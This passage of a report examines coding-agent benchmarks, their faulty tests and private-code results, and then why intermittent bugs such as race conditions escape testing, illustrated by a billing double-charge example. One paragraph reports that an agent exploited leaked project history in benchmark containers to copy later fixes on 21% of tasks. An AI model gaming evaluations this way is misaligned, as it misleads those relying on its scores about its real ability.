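In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) got a much higher figure with a more aggressive method. They had a language model write plausible but wrong patches that passed the existing tests, then write new tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 previously passing patches from the 30 leading agents, or about 20%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place.

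Some of those rejected patches may be acceptable. In one task, Django has to hand a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The reference fix converts the password to text first. The original test used a text password, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. They fail a new test that uses a number as the password. The task was to reorganise this code, and it is debatable whether that implies support for numeric passwords. A test derived from the reference fix can easily end up checking an unstated requirement. *SWE-ABS* includes a step that loosens such tests, but the 20% is probably less reliable than the 11% from Wang and colleagues, who left doubtful cases undecided.

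VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports an audit by Datacurve, the company behind the rival benchmark DeepSWE. Datacurve used a language model to judge patches for 30 random SWE-Bench Pro tasks. By this measure, the tests accepted wrong patches 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. For DeepSWE the rates were 0.3% and 1.1%. Datacurve has an interest in this result, but DeepSWE's design does address both memorised solutions and faulty tests. According to Epoch AI, its 113 tasks are written from scratch, and its hand-written graders check what the program does rather than how the code looks.

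Most of these figures come from agents of 2024 and 2025, so the rates for current agents may differ.

### Ganhotra's call for audit trails

In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes a single norm, "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Each published score would come with an account of how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed. The account would also list the hidden requirements in the tests, the precautions against leaks and the remaining uncertainty. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the developer would publish a separate score for that part.

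In the article, which *Communications of the ACM* has accepted, Ganhotra criticises OpenAI for publishing its audit findings without the labels for individual tasks. Ganhotra also points out that OpenAI and Anthropic still report their own scores despite attaching notes about memorisation to them, and wants the same standard for companies' internal benchmarks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, for example, it reported 73.1% on a benchmark called Expert-SWE but did not disclose what the tasks were or how it had checked them.

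An audit trail would help the billing company see what a score covers, though Ganhotra's list omits the tasks that benchmark builders removed because their results were unstable.

### Why a repaired benchmark would still miss the double charge

Dan and colleagues call a task valid if every solution that satisfies the instruction passes and every other solution fails. A single test run can't meet this standard for an intermittent bug. Suppose the billing company's request for faster invoices became a benchmark task, and an engineer added a test that has two workers process ten invoices and checks that each customer pays exactly once. The test checks the right property, but if the fault affects one invoice in 10,000, the faulty patch passes 99.9% of the time.

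The methods that catch wrong patches don't help much here. *SWE-ABS* adds tests for lines that the existing tests never run, but a test can run every line of both workers without making them collide. Wang and colleagues ran each of their new tests 20 times on both versions of the code. They kept a test if it always passed on one version and failed at least once on the other, so their method could in principle reveal an intermittent failure. But 20 runs of the ten-invoice test would process 200 invoices, with about a 2% chance of seeing a double charge.

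The studies of wrong patches also judge patches against the reference fix. If the company's own developers had added the second worker with the same race condition, their version would double-charge customers just as often. Comparing the two versions would show no difference, so the agent's patch would count as correct.

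## Results on private codebases

A company can rule out memorised solutions by testing agents on code that has never been public. Several teams have done this since 2025, and agents mostly scored lower than they did on public benchmarks. The size and causes of that drop determine how much the billing company should discount a public score when considering an agent for its own code.

### The startup code in SWE-Bench Pro

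SWE-Bench Pro allows the most direct comparison because Deng and colleagues used the same method on public and private code. For the private set, called the commercial set, they bought repositories from 18 startups and made 276 tasks. They started from pairs of consecutive commits, which are saved versions of the code, and kept a pair if the newer version came with tests that failed on the older one. They left out trivial changes of up to ten lines. Engineers then built a working environment for each task, rewrote the developers' notes as a problem statement, and removed tests that were irrelevant or too broad. For the public set, the team chose projects with licences such as the GPL, which they expected to keep the code out of commercial training data.

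The best scores in the paper's tables, 43.6% on the public set and 17.8% on the commercial set, make the gap look larger than it was. They belong to different models, and the public score seems to come from longer runs. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42.7% in the same public table, but only 17.6% when the team limited it to 50 steps and $2 per task. The commercial runs seem to have had the 50-step limit too, so the 2025 rows below use the limited public runs:

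| Model | Year | Public set | Commercial set | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2025 | 22.7% | 17.8% | 4.9 |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 2025 | 25.9% | 15.7% | 10.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 13.5% | 10.1% | 3.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2025 | 17.6% | 9.1% | 8.5 |
| GPT-4o | 2025 | 4.9% | 3.6% | 1.3 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 2026 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 |
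| Muse Spark | 2026 | 55.0% | 44.7% | 10.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2026 | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 |

The 2026 rows come from leaderboards for the two sets kept by Scale AI, which employs Deng and colleagues. Morph, a company that sells tools for coding agents, copied the commercial leaderboard on September 14, 2026. The four newer models used the same scaffold, mini-swe-agent, on both sets. Because the commercial set is small, their scores on it have a margin of error of about six points either way. The gap for Opus 4.6 could therefore be due to chance, but the gap for GPT-5.4 probably isn't. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra have no commercial score.

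Models can sometimes copy fixes even when a benchmark uses private code. In March 2026, a user of mini-swe-agent reported that the benchmark's containers included each project's full history, including the later fix. In that user's test of 100 tasks, Opus 4.6 exploited this on 21%. The maintainers of mini-swe-agent fixed the problem within a week, but Morph notes that Scale AI has not published which version it used for the leaderboards. If the startups' containers also included their history, some commercial scores may include copied fixes.

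### Meta's benchmark from developers' requests

*REAP* (Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark built at Meta from requests that the company's developers had typed into an AI coding assistant. The automated process for selecting tasks is called REAP, and the resulting set of 132 tasks is called Harvest.

Meta keeps its code in a monorepo, one very large repository that many teams share. Benchmark builders normally restore a repository to its state just before a change. At Meta this often fails, because the code search service covers only recent versions, command-line tools expire after 30 to 365 days, and some indexes the build system needs expire within days or weeks. REAP instead takes today's code and reverses the one change that the developer's request led to. If later edits conflict with the reversal, the task has to be removed, so the team must rebuild the benchmark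 regularly. Rebuilding has the advantage of keeping the tasks newer than the models' training data.

The assistant logs whether developers keep the code it writes, so the team could match requests with merged changes. They used only changes that came from one conversation with one request. Claude Sonnet 4.5 removed requests that no test could check, such as documentation edits, and the team dropped any request that cited the merged change by number, because an agent could look up the change. The model then selected tests that depend on the changed code. These steps narrowed tens of thousands of changes to the 132 tasks.

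To confirm that a test fails without the change, REAP runs it three times on the code with the change reversed. It counts only the third result, because early runs in Meta's build system often fail while the system is still setting up. It also discards a failure if the log matches a known infrastructure problem. The team added this check after finding that single runs let in tests that had failed for unrelated reasons. Such tests later passed even with an empty patch, which inflated the scores.

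Harvest differs from SWE-bench in several ways. Its most common language is Hack, which Meta developed and few other companies use. Refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) and new features are more common than bug fixes. The median change covers 39 lines in two files, though the largest covers 77,879 lines. The requests often use internal names without explaining them. In one, a developer complains that a search filter is "not working properly" and points to a file where it does work.

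Jha and colleagues ran five models three times each, and their average solve rates ranged from 42.9% to 58.2%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro about a point behind, a gap within the variation between runs.

These rates probably overstate how well the models would do on everything Meta's developers ask for. Each task began with a request for which a developer accepted and merged AI-written code, so requests the assistant failed to handle are largely missing. The team also acknowledges that the filters favour clear, testable requests.

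### Smaller sets with harder tasks

Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) reports much lower scores on code that the company licensed from other businesses. One of its tasks resembles the billing company's work. A service is issuing invoices without tax, and the agent must fix this before billing reopens on Monday. Some businesses on the platform set their own tax rate, some get it from an outside tax service, and some collect no tax. Exempt customers pay no tax regardless. If the tax service refuses an address, the program must report the problem and still issue the invoice. The agent works with sandbox copies of the tax service and a ledger database, so private benchmarks can include the multi-service systems that most public ones leave out.

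On Real-SWE, Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 38.8% of its attempts, GPT-6 Astra in 33.8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.2%. Anthropic lists Fable 5.1 at 81.2% and Sol at 64.6% on SWE-Bench Pro's public set. But Real-SWE has only ten tasks, and each of the eight agents attempted each task eight times. If all ten tasks were equally hard, Fable 5.1's 80 attempts would give a margin of about 11 points either way. If it always solved some tasks and never solved the others, it would effectively have only ten results, and the margin would be about 30 points. Specific Labs also chose the codebases and ran the tests, and a company that works with private code benefits from showing that such code is hard for models. The tax task is a useful example of what agents can be tested on, but the percentages are weak evidence about private code in general.

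*SWE-Bench Mobile* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 50 tasks from the iPhone app of Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company with over 300 million monthly users. The app has about 500,000 lines of Swift and Objective-C. Each task comes with a product description of about 450 words, and most also have a visual design. Among 22 combinations of agent and model, the best resolved six tasks (12%). Claude Opus 4.5 resolved six tasks with one agent but only one task with another. These models date from 2025, so current ones would probably do better.

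The most common failure, at 54%, was a missing feature flag, a switch that lets a company turn on a new feature for a few users first. Feature flags are a standard precaution against faults that testing has missed. If the billing company put its second worker behind a flag and started with 1% of invoices, it would double-charge about one customer every hundred days instead of one a day, and would have more time to notice the fault.

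But the scores depend on an unusual form of grading. The tests check the patch's text for expected kinds of edits without building or running the app, so they might reject a patch that works in an unexpected way or accept one that crashes the app.

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses mostly public code but keeps the solutions private. Engineers from Toptal, a freelance network, wrote 100 tasks for projects they knew well and could not use bugs already fixed in public. The median task description is 148 words long, while the median solution changes 471 lines. Counting partial credit, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%. Opus 5.5 earned full credit on 26.6% of attempts and Astra on 23.4%, and these figures are closer to a resolve rate.

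Each model attempted every task five times. Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks but on all five attempts on only nine, so its pass^5 is about 9%. Astra earned full credit at least once on 36 tasks and on all five attempts on 15. Astra also leads Fable 5.1 by 17 points here but trails it by five on Real-SWE. Because rankings can change this much from one benchmark to another, a company can't safely choose a model using a single small one.

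### Possible causes of the lower scores

An obvious explanation for the lower scores is that models haven't memorised the solutions, but most of these benchmarks change the code, the tasks and the grading at once, which makes the effect of memorisation hard to isolate. Chen and colleagues provide the clearest estimate. They disguised the code in SWE-bench Verified, and resolve rates fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points. The gaps for the newer models in the SWE-Bench Pro table are about the same size, so memorisation alone could account for most of them. However, models may have memorised less of SWE-Bench Pro because it is newer.

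Agents can also do well on tasks with no published solution. Vrdoljak and colleagues report that Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and two other models scored between 71.4% and 72.3% on DeepSWE, whose tasks are original changes to public projects. The projects' code was probably in the training data, so DeepSWE separates familiarity with a project from knowledge of the solution. ExpertCrowd-SWE also separates the two, but its builders selected tasks for difficulty, so its low full-credit rates do not show the effect of removing memorised solutions.

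Agents may also not know a company's languages, tools and conventions. Jha and colleagues tested this by giving an agent files in which Meta's developers explain how their code works. With basic tools, the files raised the solve rate by 6.4 points. With about three times as many tools, including better code navigation, the files made no difference or slightly lowered the rate. The model and tasks stayed the same, so this is good evidence that missing company knowledge causes an agent to fail some tasks and that better tools can make up for it. At the billing company, developers might use such a file to explain that the queue occasionally delivers an invoice twice.

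Programming language may explain part of the gap in SWE-Bench Pro. On the public set, agents generally did better in Go and Python than in JavaScript and TypeScript. Results also varied by project. Every model scored below 10% on some projects, while certain models scored above 50% on others. The public set has 11 projects and the commercial set 18, so the choice of projects alone could shift the averages by several points. Deng and colleagues ran their detailed analysis only on the public set, to avoid leaking the startups' code, so it can't show how much of the gap comes from the mix of projects and languages.

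Vague requests can lower scores sharply. When Deng and colleagues removed the lists of requirements and function names from the public tasks, GPT-5 fell from 25.9% to 8.4% and Opus 4.1 from 22.7% to 8.2%. Part of this drop is unfair, because some tests require exact names that the shortened descriptions omit. Vagueness probably doesn't explain the gap between public and commercial scores, since the startups' tasks received the same kind of clarification. It could matter more for Real-SWE, whose descriptions are deliberately brief, and for everyday use.

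*Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (2026) studied 4,782 sessions in which engineers worked with agents in JetBrains programming tools. The engineers' requests were far more varied than benchmark tasks, which usually consist of one detailed request for a feature or a bug fix. The researchers then turned verified benchmark tasks into conversations with several messages, keeping the original requirements and tests. In a pilot on 700 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, the way the requests arrived affected measured performance. *RealSWE* (2026), which is unrelated to Real-SWE, similarly tests agents on 381 existing tasks with realistic user requests. Both designs can separate the effect of the request from the effect of the code, because the code stays the same.

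Neither design covers work that spans several sessions. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) handles this by combining the requirements from related sessions into one task description. Harvest excludes such work, although a change that takes a developer several conversations is probably harder than average.

Agents also score lower on larger changes. In SWE-Bench Mobile, they resolved 18% of tasks that involved one or two files and 2% of those that involved seven or more. But nobody tested the effect of size alone, and changes to many files tend to be harder in other ways.

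### Whether the gap is only a matter of difficulty

Private tasks may be harder than public ones, and the gap in scores could close as models improve. The results for Claude Opus 4.6 support the first point. It scored 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified, 58.2% on Harvest, 51.9% on SWE-Bench Pro's public set and 47.1% on its commercial set. Harvest uses Meta's private code, which is full of internal conventions, yet Opus 4.6 did better on it than on the public projects in SWE-Bench Pro. This is likely because Harvest's changes are smaller, with a median of 39 lines compared with an average of 107 in SWE-Bench Pro. The scaffolds and grading also differed, but the type of task seems to matter at least as much as whether the code is private.

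The best score on the commercial set also rose fast, from 17.8% in 2025 to 51.5% a year later, though the 2025 limit on steps probably accounts for some of the rise. The average relative drop from the public score to the score on the startups' code shrank from about 32% to 18%.

However, the average gap in points grew from 5.7 to 10.2. Neither figure is a good guide to the trend, because both depend on how high the public scores are. A fairer comparison uses odds, the number of successes per failure. In 2025 a model's odds on the public set were on average about 1.6 times its odds on the commercial set, and for the four newer models the ratio is about 1.5. By this measure, the difference in difficulty between the commercial and public tasks has shrunk only slightly since 2025. If the ratio stayed at 1.5, a model that solved 90% of the public tasks would solve about 86% of the commercial ones,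 and the gap would look small only because both scores were close to 100%.

If the two sets differed only in difficulty, the models would also rank in roughly the same order on both. But GPT-5.4 beats Opus 4.6 by 7.2 points on the public set and trails it by 3.7 on the commercial one. The margins of error are wide enough that chance could explain the reversal, but GPT-5.4 could also benefit more from familiar code.

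Agents are getting much better at private code, and task difficulty explains a large part of their low scores on benchmarks such as Real-SWE. The SWE-Bench Pro results still suggest that agents do worse on unfamiliar code, and there is little sign that this gap is disappearing. To measure the gap in its own repository, a company would have to test agents there.

### Repeatable tests on private code

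All these results measure how often agents complete a task. Private benchmarks also mostly lack rare failures, because their builders want stable grading too. SWE-Bench Pro's stability check included the startup tasks. The graders in ExpertCrowd-SWE allow no randomness or dependence on the clock. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that tests that only read a patch can't detect concurrency problems.

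REAP is more lenient in one respect, because only the third run counts. A test that fails on 10% of runs has a 10% chance of acceptance, compared with 0.1% if it had to fail all three times. But REAP excludes tests that Meta has already marked as flaky, and it discards failures that look like timeouts. A deadlock, in which two workers each wait for the other to finish, often shows up as a timeout, so a real intermittent deadlock could easily be mistaken for an infrastructure problem.

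Running an agent several times doesn't solve this either. The eight attempts per task in Real-SWE show how consistently an agent produces a passing patch, not how consistently each patch works. Suppose an agent's patch fixes the invoice tax but also double-charges one invoice in 10,000. A grader that issued 100 invoices would have about a 1% chance of seeing a double charge. Each new attempt would produce a different patch, which would again be tested on only 100 invoices.

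The billing company could follow Meta's method with its own ticket, "invoices take too long to process". It would reverse the change that added the second worker, give an agent the developer's original request, and run the company's tests on the result. The task would be private and realistic, with no solution for the agent to remember. But the company's tests already missed the race condition once, so a patch that sometimes charges customers twice would still pass.

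## Which kinds of bugs reach production

Repeatable tests miss the double charge, and how much this matters depends on how many *escaped defects* (bugs that get through review and testing and surface only after release) are also intermittent. If almost all of them caused the same failure every time, a benchmark of repeatable tasks could in principle cover them. Engineers have tried to measure the intermittent share since the 1980s, and their estimates range from about a fifth to nearly all.

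### Bohrbugs, Heisenbugs and Mandelbugs

Tandem Computers sold systems that kept running when one part failed. In *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*, Gray (1985) analysed seven months of failure reports from more than 2,000 of these systems. He excluded some failures, mainly recurring problems of new products, which left 107. Administration, which includes maintenance and operator mistakes, caused 42% of these, software 25% and hardware 18%.

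Gray guessed that Tandem's 4 million lines of code still contained several thousand bugs, and proposed that they stopped so few systems because most bugs left in well-tested software disappear when the operation is retried. Testing removes the bugs that cause a failure every time, which Gray called *Bohrbugs*, after Niels Bohr's solid model of the atom. The remaining bugs are mostly *Heisenbugs*, which tend to vanish when a programmer looks for them. They typically involve odd hardware conditions, limits such as full storage, or race conditions.

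Gray tested this on Tandem's spooler, a program that ran as a group of cooperating processes. When one process detected an error, it stopped and a partner retried the operation. If the partner failed too, Gray counted the fault as a Bohrbug. The error logs of several dozen systems contained 132 software faults, and only one was a Bohrbug.

That result probably overstates the case for production software in general. Customers had presumably already found and reported most of the spooler's repeatable bugs. The method also counts only errors that the program detects. A billing worker that charges an invoice twice wouldn't detect an error, so it would keep running and log two normal charges.

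Michael Grottke and Kishor Trivedi later used a more exact scheme, in which intermittent bugs are called *Mandelbugs*, after Benoît Mandelbrot. A Mandelbug's failures look random for one or both of two reasons. The visible failure may come long after the fault corrupts something, so repeating the last few steps doesn't reproduce it. The failure may also depend on the program's surroundings, such as the operating system, the hardware or other programs. The double charge is a Mandelbug because it depends on the order in which two workers run. In this scheme, "Heisenbug" refers only to a Mandelbug that changes its behaviour under investigation. If adding a line of logging to the billing worker changed the timing and stopped the collisions, the fault would also be a Heisenbug.

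An *ageing-related bug* is a Mandelbug that becomes more likely to cause a failure the longer a program runs. In February 1991, a US Patriot missile-defence system in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept an Iraqi missile, which killed 28 soldiers. The system's computer counted time in tenths of a second, and an error in converting that count grew while the system stayed on. A restart would have reset the error to zero. Benchmark tests normally start a fresh program in a fresh container, so they would rarely expose such a bug.

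Operators can often keep a system running despite Mandelbugs they can't find. *Recovery from Software Failures Caused by Mandelbugs* (Grottke, Kim and colleagues, 2016) examines real cases from eleven IT systems and argues that the elusiveness of these bugs makes testing much less effective but recovery easier. *Rethinking Software Fault Tolerance* (Trivedi, Grottke and Lopez, 2024) describes IBM and Avaya servers that rely on retrying, rebooting or switching to an identical copy. But a retry is safe only if the first attempt had no lasting effect. At the billing company, retrying a charge may bill the customer twice.

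### The conditions that make a fault show

Researchers at IBM wanted to know whether a bug was repeatable and why testing had missed it. *Orthogonal Defect Classification* (Chillarege, Bhandari and colleagues, 1992) describes a scheme in which programmers label each bug as they handle it. Labeling took at most about four minutes per bug. One label, the *defect type*, records what the programmer had to correct. The eight types include wrong assignments, missing checks, and poor timing or control of shared resources. Another label, the *trigger*, records the condition that made the fault cause a failure. For the double charge, the defect type is timing and the trigger is two workers using the same invoice at once.

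*Software Triggers as a Function of Time* (Chillarege and Bassin, 1995) distinguishes triggers from symptoms, which are easy to confuse. A symptom is a sign that something has gone wrong, such as a crash or an incorrect result, while a trigger is the circumstance that brought it about. Heavy load can cause a crash on one day and a wrong total on another, and an unusual input can also cause a wrong total.

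A company can compare the triggers it meets in testing with those its customers meet. Chillarege and colleagues argue that a large difference suggests a gap in the tests. In one of their examples, field reports showed that timing triggered 12.4% of the bugs that corrupted memory in MVS, an operating system for mainframes. Boundary conditions triggered far more, although many engineers at IBM had believed that timing was the main trigger. The company therefore had more to gain from careful code inspection than from testing on more kinds of hardware.

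The mix of bugs also varies between products. In IBM's DB2 database, most field bugs surfaced under stress or heavy workloads, while those in its older IMS database were spread more evenly across triggers. A figure for software in general may therefore not describe any one codebase well.

Chillarege and Bassin classified 2,770 faults that customers encountered in a proprietary IBM operating system during its first two years in the field. Only 720, or 26%, were triggered by conditions that belong to system testing, such as error recovery, restarts, heavy load and unusual configurations. Chillarege and Bassin judged that design reviews, code inspection or tests of individual functions should have caught the rest. The 26% doesn't measure how many bugs were intermittent, because the scheme treats concurrency as something a reviewer should notice, and a failure under an unusual configuration may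 be repeatable.

The triggers also peaked at different times. Restart faults appeared almost immediately, but failures under heavy load mostly didn't appear until the second year, probably because customers didn't push the system to its limits before then. If the billing company tried out an agent during a quiet month and saw no failures under load, it would still know very little about whether they would occur in a busier month.

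### Estimates of the intermittent share

*Understanding Bohr-Mandel bugs through ODC Triggers* (Chillarege, 2011) combined the two schemes by sorting triggers into those that suggest Bohrbugs and those that suggest Mandelbugs. In one product in the field, roughly 20% to 40% of the bugs were Mandelbugs, and the share varied little between components. Chillarege calls this very comparable to the results of *An empirical investigation of fault types in space mission system software* (Grottke, Nikora and Trivedi, 2010), which classified faults in the on-board software of 18 NASA missions.

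The share of Mandelbugs in the product Chillarege studied fell as the product aged. Gray's reasoning implies that it should have risen, because users would meet the repeatable bugs first and have them fixed. One product isn't enough to settle this, and Chillarege doesn't generalise from it.

The most detailed evidence comes from open-source systems that store and process data across many machines. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) examines a random sample of 198 user-reported failures in Cassandra, HBase, HDFS, Hadoop MapReduce and Redis. The sample includes only high-priority tickets and excludes those that the same person reported and took on to fix, because these probably came from testing. Two researchers examined each failure separately before agreeing on a classification.

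They found that 147 of the failures, or 74%, were deterministic, which means that the right events in the right order always produce the failure. The other 51 also depended on timing:

| Source of the uncertainty | Failures |
|---|---|
| Timing between an outside event and a step inside the program | 27 |
| Another thread interferes with steps that should run as a unit | 13 |
| Threads wait for each other forever | 3 |
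| Threads slow each other down by competing for a lock | 4 |
| Operating system or outside libraries | 4 |

A tester can control at least half of the timing in the 27 failures at the top of the table by choosing when the outside event happens. Yuan and colleagues give an HBase example in which newly written data disappeared if it arrived during one stage of recovery from a network error. The developers' patch included a unit test that simulates the events in that order, which made the failure repeatable. Interference between threads was much harder to reproduce, and the researchers had to insert delays into the code to trigger it. Failures caused by such interference make up about 7% of the sample, and the double charge is closest to this group.

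Deterministic failures can still be hard to find. In one HDFS failure, a user uploads a file and then adds to it, and later an operator connects another machine. Adding to the file changes the version number of the stored data but not the number in the queue of data to copy. When the new machine joins, the numbers don't match and the system doesn't make a second copy, so losing one machine could destroy the data. These three steps cause the failure every time, but presumably no tester had tried them in that order. In the whole sample, 77% of the failures needed more than one event, and the order mattered in 88% of those.

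A repeatable bug can be just as rare in use as an intermittent one. Gray cites an IBM study by Edward Adams, which found that most bugs are very unlikely to be seen again.

The estimates differ partly because they count different things:

| Source | What it covers | Intermittent share |
|---|---|---|
| Gray | 132 faults in the logs of one Tandem program | 99% |
| Chillarege | Field bugs in one product | About 20–40% |
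| Yuan and colleagues | 198 severe failures in five open-source systems | 26% |

One bug could appear many times in Gray's logs, which record what happened while the program ran, but Yuan and colleagues counted each distinct failure once. They also used only tickets for failures that developers had confirmed and fixed, and developers are less likely to do either when they can't reproduce the failure. The true share is therefore probably above 26% for systems of this kind, though nothing suggests it is near Gray's 99%.

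Gray's and IBM's figures come from proprietary software like the billing company's, but they are more than thirty years old, which is another reason for caution. Companies now run their software across far more machines, which creates more opportunities for race conditions, but they also have better tools for catching these bugs.

### What it takes to trigger a race condition

In *Learning from Mistakes* (2008), Lu, Park and colleagues looked only at concurrency bugs. They searched the bug databases of MySQL, Apache, Mozilla and OpenOffice for words such as "race" and "deadlock", randomly picked about 500 reports with a clear explanation and a fix, and confirmed 105 concurrency bugs by hand. The sample shows what has to happen for such bugs to cause a failure, but not how common they are, and it leaves out any that nobody managed to explain.

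A particular order between two threads guarantees the failure in 96% of the bugs, and in 92% that order has to cover no more than four memory accesses or similar operations. The billing fault fits this description, except that separate programs are accessing a database. Two workers each read and write the status of one invoice, for a total of four accesses. Heavy traffic makes the failing order more likely, but a test that forces that order needs only one invoice.

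Programmers still found these bugs hard to fix. Of the 57 Mozilla bugs in the sample, 17 had at least one faulty patch before the final one. Of the 23 faulty patches, six made the original failure less frequent without eliminating it, five introduced a new concurrency bug, and twelve introduced another kind of bug.

The most common fix for a deadlock was to stop one thread from taking a lock. In several reports, the developers wrote that this would create another concurrency bug, a race condition, but did it anyway because they thought the race was unlikely to occur.

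In systems like the billing service, failures can also depend on the order of messages between machines. *[Paper review] TaxDC* (2016) reviews a study of such bugs by Leesatapornwongsa, Lukman, Lu and Gunawi, and describes them as nondeterministic and extremely difficult to detect, diagnose and fix in production.

### Severe failures from simple mistakes

Yuan and colleagues found good evidence that the worst outages usually come from mishandled errors, not from the most elusive bugs. They classified 48 of the 198 failures they studied as catastrophic because all or most users lost their data or their normal access to the system. In 92% of these, the program detected an error that need not have been serious and then handled it incorrectly. Only 25% of the other failures involved incorrect error handling.

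Many of the mistakes were elementary. HBase splits a table in two when it grows too large. In one case an unreliable file system made the split fail, and the error handler only wrote a line to the log. HBase had removed its record of the old table but had not yet created the new ones, so the data was lost. In a MapReduce failure, the error handler contained a log message and a "TODO" comment. An operator had to log in to each of 4,000 machines to stop the stranded programs.

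Trivial mistakes like these accounted for 35% of the catastrophic failures. In another 23%, the error handler was so wrong that any test that ran it would have exposed the fault. The team wrote a simple checker for the trivial patterns, and it found 121 new bugs in nine widely used systems whose developers already used other checking tools.

Extra tests like those in *SWE-ABS* can do little to catch the double charge, but they could catch many faulty error handlers. Of all 198 failures, 77% could be reproduced with a unit test, and 98% needed no more than three machines. Benchmark builders who looked for severe production failures could therefore turn many of them into stable tasks.

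This doesn't mean that a test would have existed beforehand. Yuan and colleagues worked backwards from failures that developers had already explained, which makes writing a test much easier. Their sample of catastrophic failures is also uneven, since 21 of the 48 came from HBase.

Their definition of "catastrophic" depends on how many users a failure affects at once. Of the 44 failures that produced incorrect results, only one met it. A fault that double-charges one customer a day would not meet it, even if it cost the company more in refunds and lost business than an hour's outage. Simple mistakes in error handling may cause most large outages but few of the small, steady losses that a billing company would worry about.

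### Six bugs in the billing service

The table applies these schemes to six invented but plausible bugs, using the trigger names from Chillarege and Bassin. The last column shows whether each bug could become a SWE-bench-style task.

| Bug | Trigger | When it causes a failure | Kind | Possible benchmark task? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The service charges yen invoices 100 times too much | Test variation (an unusual input) | Every time | Bohrbug | Yes |
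| The card processor answers late, and the error handler charges again | Recovery | Every time the answer is late | Bohrbug | Yes, with a fake card processor |
| A new database version sends dates in a format the service can't read | Software configuration | Every time on that version | Bohrbug | Only if the container has that version |
| A worker crashes between charging a card and writing "paid", and charges again after restarting | Restart | Only if the crash falls in that gap | Mandelbug | Only if the test crashes the worker there |
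| Two workers read the same invoice as unpaid, and both charge the card | Concurrency | About once in 10,000 invoices | Mandelbug | Only if the test forces the order |
| A worker keeps every invoice in memory and crashes after three weeks | Workload volume | More likely the longer it runs | Ageing-related | Only if the test measures memory use |

The late answer is a borderline case because it comes from outside the program, like the causes of many Mandelbugs, but a tester can produce it at will. Yuan and colleagues treat an unreachable machine as an ordinary input because a tester can produce that at will too.

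Here also, a bug's severity does not predict how hard it is to reproduce. The yen bug does the most damage per invoice, but it is the easiest to turn into a benchmark task. A company that sells in Japan would probably discover it on the first day.

The late answer, the crash and the collision between workers all charge a customer's card twice. The nightly query would flag the double charge without showing which bug caused it. An agent that received one of these reports might add a lock that keeps the workers apart. That patch would fix the collision and could pass every test written for it, but customers would still be charged twice whenever the card processor was slow.

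The collision could become a stable task with some extra work. A test could use a fake card processor that delays the first worker's charge for a second while another worker starts on the same invoice. The faulty code would then charge twice on almost every run, and a correct lock would prevent the second charge. Such a test would pass the stability filters that remove intermittent bugs, provided the database and the queue also fit in the container. But only someone who already understood the collision would think to write it, and benchmark builders mostly rely on the original developers' tests.

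Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DDBench*, took on this extra work for 60 historical bugs from 13 open-source distributed systems. An AI agent wrote a test for each bug and revised it until the test reliably failed on the faulty code and passed on the repaired code. The team dropped any case that was still unstable after five revisions, and five researchers reviewed the rest. They sorted the bugs by the kind of reasoning needed to diagnose them:

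| Family | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in coordination and recovery between machines | 19 | 31.7% |
| Races, deadlocks and similar concurrency hazards | 11 | 18.3% |
| Copies of the data that disagree | 11 | 18.3% |
| Crashes caused by a particular input | 10 | 16.7% |
| Problems with resources or message delivery | 9 | 15.0% |

This is close to classifying the benchmark bugs by trigger, but not identical. Lost updates count as disagreeing copies even when the cause is timing, so more than 11 of the bugs may originally have been intermittent. The shares are also weak evidence of how common each family is in production, because the team looked specifically for bugs that span several processes or depend on the order of events. Every test had to fail reliably, so DDBench includes only those intermittent bugs whose timing an agent managed to control within five revisions.

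## What studies of flaky tests show

Developers tend to see flaky tests, which both pass and fail on the same version of the code, as a nuisance. When one fails, they run it again, and if it passes, they carry on. At the billing company, this habit could let double charges reach customers. Suppose a test sends 1,000 invoices through the two workers and checks for double charges. It would fail on about one run in ten, and a developer who doesn't know about the race condition would probably think the test was badly written.

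### Why a test can pass and fail on the same code

Luo, Hariri and colleagues (2014), in *An Empirical Analysis of Flaky Tests*, searched the change history of the Apache Software Foundation's open-source projects for the word fragments "intermit" and "flak". They found 486 changes that each seemed to repair a different flaky test, examined 201 of them from 51 projects, and could classify the cause of 161. The most common cause was asynchronous work, which a program starts without waiting for it to finish:

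| Cause | Tests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Asynchronous work | 74 | A test starts a server, pauses for two seconds and checks that the server is online. It fails if the server takes longer. |
| Thread races | 32 | One thread reads through a shared table while another changes it, and the program reports an error. |
| Test order | 19 | Several tests read a file that another test writes. They fail if they run first. |
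| Resource leaks | 11 | The program never gives back its database connections, so a later test may find none left. |
| Network | 10 | A test can't reach a remote server. |
| Time | 5 | Midnight passes while the test is running, and the date changes. |
| Randomness | 4 | A test fails only when a random one-byte number is exactly 0. |

The causes of flaky tests vary with the language and the kind of software. Luo and colleagues found only one test that wrongly relied on the order of items in an unordered collection. At Uber, this mistake accounted for a third of the *FlakyGuard* repairs that developers accepted, probably because Go, the language used there, doesn't guarantee the order of items in a map.

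In the Apache sample, 78% of the flaky tests were already flaky when first written, and they stayed that way for an average of 388 days. Nearly all of them could fail on any operating system or hardware.

### When the fault is in the product

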